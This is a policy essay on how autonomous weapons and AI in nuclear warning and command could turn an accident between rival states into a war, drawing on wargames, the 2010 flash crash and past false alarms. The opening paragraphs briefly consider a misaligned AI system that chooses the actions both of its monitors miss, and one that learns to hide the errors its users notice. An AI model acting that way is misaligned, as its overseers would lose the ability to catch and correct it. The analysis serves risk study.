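Normal-accident theory assumes that parts do not adapt to the people overseeing them. The relief valve at Three Mile Island would have stuck whether or not anyone was watching. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same action one time in 10,000. A common fault of the kind Sagan described could raise that to one in 100. But a misaligned system that could predict what both monitors miss might choose those actions, and neither figure would then be much use for estimating the chance of catching it.

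Scharre considers an intelligent opponent, but only an enemy who hacks or deceives the weapon from outside, not the weapon itself. This gap hardly matters for much military AI, such as a radar classifier, which has no plans and no model of its operators. It matters more for a system that can plan and can model how people check its work. Even Ding's remedy would need care with such a system, because if developers train it on its users' complaints, it may learn to avoid the mistakes users notice and keep making the ones they don't.

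## How an AI accident between rivals could lead to war

The usual account of how a shot from an uncrewed vessel becomes a war has five links:

1. An AI system does something its commander did not want.
2. The rival sees what the system did but not what the commander wanted.
3. The rival's leaders conclude that the act was hostile.
4. They prepare for war, or they strike.
5. The first state, which ordered no attack, takes this for aggression and responds.

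Breaking any one link stops the chain. If each of the four links after the shot held half the time, one in 16 such shots would lead to war. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but researchers have some idea of what raises or lowers them.

### What the rival can see

A system can act against its commander's intent without malfunctioning. Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) gives the example of the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human captain given this order may hold fire when a frigate comes too close, because sinking the frigate would defeat the order's purpose. An autonomous vessel follows its programming, and its programmers cannot foresee every encounter. Horowitz and Scharre thought even the most advanced AI of 2021 could not understand such an order. A current language model can explain what the order means, but a weapon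 with a badly specified objective may still fail to follow it.

Leaders who send autonomous vessels into a crisis commit in advance to responses they might not choose when the time comes. They also cannot recall a vessel that is out of radio contact. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news had not reached them. Autonomous forces could likewise fight on after a ceasefire.

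Better testing would make an accident less likely. States could also keep autonomous systems out of some disputed areas, though a government may fear that staying away would weaken its claim to them. Another proposal is to program every autonomous vessel to fire only if someone fires on it first. If all sides did this, no vessel should start a fight unless a faulty sensor registers a shot that never happened.

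The second link is an old problem that software makes worse. A government can never be sure that a foreign officer was following orders. After a human error, the officer's government can put the officer on trial, but Horowitz notes how hard it is to signal that an act was an accident when software caused it. If the navy showed the rival its code, this would help the rival defeat the navy's other vessels, and the rival still could not tell whether the same code had been aboard the vessel in the accident.

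CNAS suggests marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, so that a rival at least knows that a human may not have chosen to fire. The marks help only if states have good reason to use them honestly. A navy that wanted an excuse for a deliberate attack could mark a remotely controlled vessel as autonomous. Hotlines and incident agreements would give the two sides a way to talk, but the rival would still have to decide whether to believe what it was told.

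At the third link, fear affects how leaders read the evidence. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma was the fear of being exploited. Leaders who dismiss a real attack as an accident may lose their fleet, so they have a reason to assume the worst. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* observes that rivals tend to see hostile intent even in efforts to make nuclear forces harder to destroy, which might otherwise calm a crisis.

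Suppose the rival's leaders had put the chance of a planned attack at 5%, and believe that a shot like this is ten times as likely if an attack is under way as it is otherwise. They should then raise their estimate to about 34%. If they knew that these vessels sometimes misfire, they might think the shot only three times as likely, and the estimate would rise to about 14%. A public record of past accidents could therefore calm a crisis, but it would also make it easier for a state to pass off the first shot of a real attack as an accident.

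### When striking first looks safer

In an analysis first published in 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the danger of surprise attack to a householder going downstairs at night with a gun and finding a burglar who also has one (Schelling, 1980, *The Strategy of Conflict*). Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

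The same reasoning applies to two states with missiles. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself (because some enemy missiles survive and hit back), and 0 if neither strikes. If its leaders believe the rival will attack with probability *p*, their expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds 60%. After the shot in the strait, leaders who put the chance of attack at 34% would wait, because an expected loss of 34 is less than 60.

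If AI let this state track most of the other side's mobile missiles and submarines, fewer would survive a first strike to hit back. The loss from striking first would fall to 20, and the threshold for striking would fall to 20%. The same leaders, with the same 34% estimate, would then do better to strike, even though the accident is no worse and they are no more aggressive than before.

Tracking can also be dangerous when only the vessel's owner has it. Suppose the owner can track the rival's missiles but the rival has no tracking, so the rival's threshold for striking is still 60%. The rival knows that an attack would now carry little risk for the owner, so even before the shot it puts the chance of an attack at 15% instead of 5%. The shot then raises its estimate to about 64%, which is above its threshold, so it strikes.

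A secure second-strike capability, by contrast, weakens the incentive to strike first. If the enemy can retaliate in full even after being hit, striking first brings a loss close to 100, and leaders would gain from it only if they were almost certain that the enemy was about to attack.

The example leaves out a great deal. Leaders do not know how much harm each choice would do, and they have other options, such as sending submarines to sea or calling the rival. Some of these options are also risky, because a rival that sees missiles being moved out of their bases may think an attack is more likely.

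Schelling found that mutual fear could not multiply a small risk into a large one between two rational players who both know the basic risk of a mistaken or irrational attack. If that risk is large enough to make one of them strike, both do; otherwise, fear of the other's fear adds nothing to it. In Schelling's own example, which used different payoffs, the threshold for striking was 50%.

But the risk can multiply if people shoot out of nervousness, because each person's nervousness makes the other more nervous. It can also multiply when warning systems make mistakes. A state that fears an attack may decide to act on weaker evidence. It will then miss fewer real attacks but have more false alarms, any of which might lead it to attack by mistake. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival has a reason to act on weaker evidence too. After an accident in the strait, both sides might therefore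 be less patient with a strange radar contact than they would have been before the accident.

Schelling concluded from the model that a state can gain by making itself less able to surprise its rival, or by paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it. By this logic, a navy might be safer if it could not find all of its rival's submarines. But it would be hard to prove to the rival that it lacked this ability, since nobody can show that a tracking program has no copies.

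### Can AI find the missiles and submarines?

The threshold falls from 60% to 20% only if AI tracking works, or if leaders believe it will. Horowitz describes how such tracking might work. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence, almost in real time. Navies could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect passing submarines. Algorithms could also help decide where to search.

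Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. An attacker who knows where a launcher is must still send its location to a weapon, and the weapon must reach it before it moves. The attacker has to do this for every launcher at once, across a large country, while the enemy tries to hide them. Suppose the enemy has 50 launchers and each attack has an independent 95% chance of success. The chance of destroying all 50 is about 8%, and on average two or three would survive. If each survivor carries a nuclear missile, the attacker could lose two or three cities.

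Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have little power and communicating under water is difficult. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts expected, and AI has often done so. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research, and it took less than ten. Better software cannot remove the limits that batteries and seawater impose, so his doubts about submarines seem more reliable than any forecast about algorithms.

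But leaders act on what they believe. If they overrate a new tracking system, as early users of a technology often do, they may estimate the cost at 20 when it is actually 60.

Horowitz's broader reply is that militaries want their weapons to work, so commanders have good reason to test whether a vessel will fire on the wrong ship and to keep it out of service until it passes. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. Even a very fast conventional defeat might not cause panic, because nuclear war plans already account for that possibility.

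A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from AI that might be faster but less reliable. Horowitz suggests this may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and has shown more interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be more tempted by automation. Autocrats have another motive to automate, because machines would reduce their dependence on soldiers they do not trust.

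This argument is persuasive about states that are confident their forces are secure, but the danger remains with the states whose forces are least secure, which also have the most reason to strike early in a crisis. And a confident state may lose its confidence if a rival gets better at tracking its forces.

The claim that militaries want working weapons is also less reassuring about ordinary naval vessels than about nuclear forces. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that militaries arguably treat safety as secondary when they fear falling behind, and that they may accept accidents because accidents are routine even in training.

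Horowitz admits that it is too early for an empirical assessment. This limitation applies to his own second-strike argument as much as to the warnings he answers. He says the coming years will show how less confident states behave.

### How a limited reply could spread

Suppose the rival answers the shot by bombing the vessel's home port. The rival's leaders see this as a limited reply to an attack. The vessel's owners know they ordered no attack, so the raid looks unprovoked to them. According to Johnson, the security dilemma commonly produces escalation this way, when a threatened state responds and the other side mistakes the response for aggression.

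Autonomous weapons make it easier for a government to mistake retaliation for an unprovoked attack. A government that ordered a shot knows why its rival is retaliating. But if an autonomous vessel fires while out of contact, its government may not learn of the shot until the rival bombs the vessel's port. The government could prevent this misunderstanding by quickly finding out what happened and admitting it before the rival responds.

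If they retaliate instead, the war can become nuclear without any further accident. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) traces this danger mainly to the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and military plans that favor attack. All three could operate in the strait. To protect its ships, the owner's navy might destroy the command posts that direct the rival's anti-ship missiles. If the same posts also control nuclear missiles, the rival may fear that it is about to lose those too.

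The Pentagon has acknowledged this danger. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* quotes a 2019 Defense Department report which said that attacks on command centers for China's conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures". The report gave American planners no guidance on how to handle this risk. They could leave these command centers off their target lists, and China could separate its conventional and nuclear command systems, but each step has a military drawback.

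Johnson argues that AI would aggravate the causes Posen identified, because it could make conventional weapons look more threatening to nuclear forces and would leave less time to correct a misunderstanding. His article is theoretical, so it explains how pressure to escalate could build but not how often it does.

### Shootdowns that did not lead to war

The best evidence that an AI accident between rivals can stop short of war comes from attacks on drones. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether military professionals respond less forcefully when they lose a drone than when they lose a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played one game. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory.

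The scenarios were identical except for the aircraft. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost a crewed plane with four people aboard. All three teams that lost the crewed plane proposed military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crewed plane was 1 in 35.

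The teams that had lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. But they also joked about the drone, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew were angrier and more willing to take risks. Two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to limit escalation, and one team chose to hit military hangars because few people were likely to die there.

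Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had survived. The survey makes the result more convincing than the seven games alone. Still, all the officers were American, nobody played the enemy, and civilian leaders might have worried more about public opinion.

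Past incidents are consistent with the idea that shooting down a drone is less likely to cause escalation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On June 20, 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025 and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down, without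 a wider war.

In all these cases the drone was the target, but in the strait it has killed the rival's sailors, so the rival's leaders are in much the same position as the three teams that wanted to strike. The findings are more encouraging about how retaliation might go. The rival could sink the vessel that fired, which would punish its owner without killing anyone, and the owner would probably accept that loss more easily than a raid on a port. It is much less certain that the rival's public would accept the sinking of one empty vessel as enough retaliation for the loss of a crew.

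Restraint after each incident could also lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. He also warns that leaders who think drones are cheap may use them in more confrontations, which is a form of moral hazard. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year between crewed ships, each with a 1% chance of leading to war. If uncrewed vessels cut that chance to 0.2% but raise incidents to 100 a year, the expected number of wars doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year.

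## Fighting at machine speed and the idea of a flash war

In the strait, the rival's leaders had a few hours to decide what the shot meant. If the rival's ships are automated too, their software may fire back before any leader hears of the first shot. A flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than humans can intervene.

The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) drew the comparison early, and Scharre developed it in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and in the "Flash War" part of the book *Army of None*. Scharre argues that militaries automate for the same reason as trading firms, because the faster side wins. Chinese military academics had already speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point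 at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. Speed made trading firms a great deal of money, but it also led to crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Scharre points out that battlefields have no such mechanism.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator, the CFTC, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Selling that many contracts would normally have taken about five hours, according to Defense One, but the program did it in 20 minutes.

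High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. The reselling added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other buyers withdrew. The main share indexes, which had already lost about 4% that day, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes.

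At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to stop falling prices from triggering more and more automatic sell orders. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that the price then rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in three minutes, a gain of 3.8%.

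### When two rules feed each other

A simpler case from the following year shows how such a spiral can start. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes two Amazon booksellers who each offered a new copy of an out-of-print work on fly genetics. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and would have to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order.

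If the two multiples are *a* and *b*, each full round multiplies the price by *ab*, so a price that starts at *p* reaches *p*(*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The price shrinks if *ab* is less than 1 and grows without limit if it is more than 1. Here *ab* was about 1.268, which raises the price almost elevenfold in ten rounds. A copy that started at $135 would pass $23 million after 51 rounds. The real price peaked on April 18. The next day somebody noticed, and the first seller's copy dropped to $106.23.

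One of these programs always undercut the other, which shows that a rule that looks restrained can still contribute to a spiral. Each round took a day, so speed did not cause the growth. But if the programs had responded to each other every second, the same 51 rounds would have taken less than a minute, and nobody could have stepped in.

Suppose two navies program their vessels to answer an attack with equal force, but the sensors on both sides overcount incoming missiles by 10%. Each side then fires 11 missiles for every 10 it receives, so each side's salvos grow by a factor of 1.21 (1.1 × 1.1) per round and more than double in four rounds. If one side instead fires 1.2 times what it receives and the other fires 0.75 times, the factor is 0.9 and the exchange dies out. It may still be a serious battle, because a side that opened with 10 missiles would fire 100 in all.

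Few real systems follow rules this simple. Even the flash crash involved many programs with different rules, as well as people who stopped buying out of fear. The arithmetic shows that two systems working as designed can enter a spiral, but not how often this would happen.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that explored a question its lead author, Yuna Wong, put this way in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" The game was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated East Asia, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

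The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published a summary of the moves in December 2020. After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

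China began unrestricted submarine operations, and the losses included an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

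RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but in the Foundation's summary, most of the trouble comes from misunderstanding. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the one-ship blockade. China may have thought it safe to attack craft with nobody aboard, but a series of such attacks led to a lethal response. Lin-Greenberg's officers had similarly treated the loss of a drone as minor. The allies' fully autonomous missile defenses were the clearest case of machine speed, and they did not provoke any escalation.

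The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This can make a threat both more believable and more dangerous, because it leaves people less room to back down. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when the other side is signaling that it wants to de-escalate.

RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are in the line of fire, as was broadly true of the American and Japanese forces. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as was the case for China's forces. However, the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves. A government that read the report could reasonably conclude that human control is safer but still fear that keeping it would mean losing.

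This is thin evidence from a single game, and RAND called the report exploratory. Other players might have behaved differently, and the designers had to imagine how the machines would act because neither country had such forces in large numbers. RAND also did not compare the game with an otherwise identical one without AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) later used a stronger design. In the early 2023 crisis games behind *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS randomly assigned experienced national security professionals different levels of knowledge about a rival's AI.

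### What stops a market and what stops a battle

An exchange can stop all trading at once because every trade passes through its computers. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for any individual stock whose price moved too far. The exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices on the afternoon of the crash. Nobody can freeze two rival fleets or undo the sinking of a frigate. The five-second pause in trading also worked because traders who thought the contract was now cheap came back to buy, whereas rival fleets might use such a pause only to reload.

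War has limits that markets lack, including ammunition. Suppose the navy's 40 vessels carry eight missiles each, and its first salvo is six missiles, with later salvos growing at the same rate as the price of the fly book. The navy would run out of missiles during its twelfth salvo. If a missile takes two minutes to reach the other fleet, that would be about 44 minutes after the first shot. The two capitals would have time to speak by telephone, but by the end of those 44 minutes the navy would have fired all 320 missiles.

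A wider war would usually need political decisions as well. Vessels that return each other's fire cannot bomb a port or move an army unless leaders have authorized it in advance. The battle could still pressure those leaders to act, and AI could also shorten the time they have for nuclear decisions.

Automation speeds up an exchange of attacks most when the human decision is the slowest part. If a missile flies for 20 minutes and officers take 10 minutes to choose a reply, automating the choice shortens that round of attack and reply by a third. If a cyberattack arrives in a tenth of a second, automating the same 10-minute choice makes the round about 6,000 times faster.

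The analogy therefore fits cyber operations best. A Defense One essay describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose network defenses automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source. Each counterattack triggers another, and the growing volume may cross preset limits that extend the retaliation to new networks. Neither side would run out of weapons, as it could with missiles. Officials who notice in time face a prisoner's dilemma, because whichever country stops first leaves itself open to the other. The essay acknowledges that tracing and striking back is extremely hard, and that the United States neither did this automatically nor planned to. Much of the damage would also be easier to repair than a sunken ship.

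Missile defense needs machine speed but is less likely to cause an escalating spiral, since an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the enemy nothing new to respond to. The main danger is that the interceptor is mistaken for something else or hits the wrong target, as in Arnold and Toner's Bering Strait scenario or the Patriot shootdowns. Drone swarms fall in between. Two swarms at close range could exchange fire faster than anyone could follow, but their batteries and weapons would soon run out. The Sasakawa article places swarms among the slower systems that people can still supervise.

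### What recent wars show

Ukraine has been the largest test of drones in war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. *Tomorrow's Technology in Today's War* (Konaev, 2023) found that the uses of AI described in public reports mostly supported human decisions, for example by analyzing data, processing intercepted communications and informing the choice of targets.

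The mass use of drones has not led to a flash war, but the conditions for one were mostly missing. People flew most of the drones, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so software had little opportunity to start one. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were a closer test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both sent large numbers of drones. The fighting ended when senior officers agreed by telephone to stop. These wars are good evidence that armies can use huge numbers of drones without losing control of a conflict, but much weaker evidence about what would happen between two forces whose weapons choose their own targets and respond to each other.

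Governments may also avoid that situation on purpose. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects American policymakers to limit their use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

### Circuit breakers for weapons

A navy could build limits into its own vessels, such as a cap on the number of missiles they fire without new orders, a fixed operating area or a set time after which they stop. It could also keep a human in the loop, which Defense One calls a "human circuit breaker", but this works only if that person has enough time and information.

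The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that unless every side in a conflict has a way to halt its systems, human involvement may only delay escalation. This is too pessimistic if the rival's systems only respond to what they receive, because one side can then end the spiral alone. If the rival responds with 1.27 times what it receives, the navy needs to respond with less than about 79% of what it receives to bring the product of the two ratios below 1.

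But this restraint means the navy would fire less than its enemy in every round, and an enemy that worked out the rule could exploit it. Once Eisen and his friends could predict the booksellers' prices to five digits, they immediately started thinking of ways to exploit them. Restraint would also fail against a rival whose systems attack on their own schedule, regardless of how much fire they receive in return.

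Rivals could agree on caps in advance, so that no side bears the disadvantage alone. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argued that the lack of any framework for encounters between rival states' autonomous weapons could lead to escalation. Compliance with such an agreement would be hard to verify, because a cap is set in software that a navy can change overnight.

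Ordinary testing would not reveal the danger either. Both booksellers' programs followed their owners' instructions and would have passed any test of whether they did. Whether the price kept rising depended on the product of the two multiples, which neither seller could calculate from its own program alone. A navy has the same problem when a rival's software is secret. It can test its vessels against simulated opponents, but the results are only as good as its guess about how the real ones will respond. Two fleets could therefore destroy each other even if neither had a hostile goal and every vessel did what its own navy intended.

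## AI in nuclear warning and command

If the battle in the strait destroyed both fleets, each government would have to watch for a nuclear attack. Leaders had a few hours to judge the first shot, but they would have far less time to judge a nuclear warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the usual time to check a warning and choose a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

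Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that a very large number of ordinary military networks and sensors also feed into these systems or could.

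### From sensor to launch order

A warning and the response to it pass through five stages, and AI could enter at any of them:

1. **Detection.** Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and radars track the missile. American systems already do part of this automatically, as Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. AI could also notice when a sensor is faulty.
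2. **Fusion.** Operators combine data from satellites, radars and intelligence, and judge whether an attack is under way. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would find connections human analysts might miss.
3. **Options.** Advisers tell the leader how the country could respond. AI could help to prepare plans in peacetime, or propose responses during a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive a menu of options from an algorithm that leaves out more creative solutions.
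4. **Communications.** The leader's order travels down a human chain of command, whose members check that it is genuine. AI could help protect these networks from hackers, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention Pentagon work on this.
5. **Launch.** Crews fire the missiles. AI could also steer the vehicle that carries the weapon. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) gives the example of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

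Nuclear-armed drones and ballistic missiles both lack crews, but firing a missile is a decision to attack, whereas a navy could send a drone on patrol before anyone had made that decision. The navy would then depend on the drone's radio link and software to control it. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that such links fail. In 2017, the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

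### Advice and authority

The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that there is no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch. Most serious proposals would have AI supply information or advice and leave the authority to launch with a human.

Lin gives an example of how human authority over nuclear weapons might mean little in practice. Suppose software handles everything from the raw satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, which satisfies any promise to keep a human in the loop. But the leader's only information about the supposed attack comes from the software, and automation bias makes people reluctant to overrule it.

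The wording of an AI system's warning can affect how an analyst responds. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fueled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information, while the label "preparing to launch" implies an intent that the images may not support.

AI can also affect a nuclear decision from outside NC3. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarize intercepted messages, and a colleague puts the summary into an assessment of the enemy's plans. When the assessment reaches the president, nobody in the room may know that AI was used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would be hard to enforce once such tools are part of ordinary office software.

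Shared satellites raise the same problem as command posts that control both conventional and nuclear missiles. SIPRI notes that the United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack such satellites, and an attack of this kind could set off a nuclear crisis even if neither side had put AI into its nuclear command.

### Petrov's false alarm

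On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental ballistic missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because the number of missiles was suspiciously low for an attack and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation.

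Depp and Scharre use the case to argue that people understand context in a way that automated systems often do not. The case supports this argument less than it first appears to, because engineers could program both of Petrov's checks. Software can count missiles and wait for radar to confirm what a satellite has detected. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a potential attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

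An American false alarm from November 1979 is better evidence for their view. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. A realistic tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so the number of missiles would look right and the data from different sensors would match. Lin concludes that an AI system responsible for combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the data to see that the alarm was false. But Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. A system connected directly to the radars, and not to the computer with the tape, might have registered that they were detecting no missiles.

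### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a warning system detects nearly every real attack and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It sounds as if leaders should believe it. But if the daily chance of an attack is *a* and the daily chance of a false alarm is *f*, the chance that an alarm is real is about *a*/(*a* + *f*), which depends on how likely an attack was to begin with:

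| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 91% |
| Crisis that also confuses the sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 9% |

In 10 million peacetime days, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. In 100,000 crisis days, it would raise about ten real alarms and one false one. Leaders should therefore almost certainly ignore an alarm in peacetime and believe an identical one in a crisis.

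Better software can reduce *f* but cannot measure *a*, which is a judgment about the enemy's intentions. Frightened leaders may overestimate *a*. If they believe they are in the second row of the table when they are in the first, they will treat an alarm that is 99% likely to be false as 91% likely to be real.

The third row matters because a crisis can also increase false alarms, for the same reasons that it would cause errors in the vessel's radar classifier. The false-alarm rate in the first two rows is optimistically low, at one in about 274 years. The American and Soviet false alarms described above happened less than four years apart.

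A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if it fails independently of the first. Both would then raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days, and a peacetime alarm from both would be real about 99.9% of the time. But if one false alarm in ten came from a fault that affected both sensors, as a training tape might, they would agree on a false alarm once in a million days, and a joint peacetime alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require agreement between two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. The benefit would depend on how different the systems' mistakes were.

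### Training on attacks that never happened

Software can learn what a launch looks like from countries' frequent missile tests, but it has no real example of a nuclear missile attack because there has never been one. Agahi therefore expects AI to be better at detecting a launch than at deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context.

Developers can train warning software on simulated attacks, but the software then learns what its developers expect an attack to look like. Real sensor recordings come mostly from peacetime, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions.

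Simulated attacks also make the software's confidence hard to interpret. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it reports an attack with 99.9% confidence. This means the data are about 1,000 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is not. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10 million, the report raises it to only about 1 in 10,000. To correct the displayed figure, the developers would need the real chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

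Testing cannot quickly establish that a warning system rarely raises false alarms. To be 95% sure from experience alone that it raises fewer than one in 100,000 days, engineers would have to watch it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without seeing any.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it mainly information that fit their existing belief in American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was much simpler than modern machine learning, but a modern system given similarly selective data could make the same error.

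Governments also worry about missing a real attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) observes that this fear can push states to adopt more AI and automation, and to adopt them faster.

The danger of a false alarm depends on which nuclear weapons a country has. A country with missiles in fixed silos may plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads can destroy them, whereas one that could still retaliate after an attack can wait. Lin therefore argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command separately from a country's forces and plans. Giving up silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms whatever software a country used, though Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

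### Giving up control on purpose
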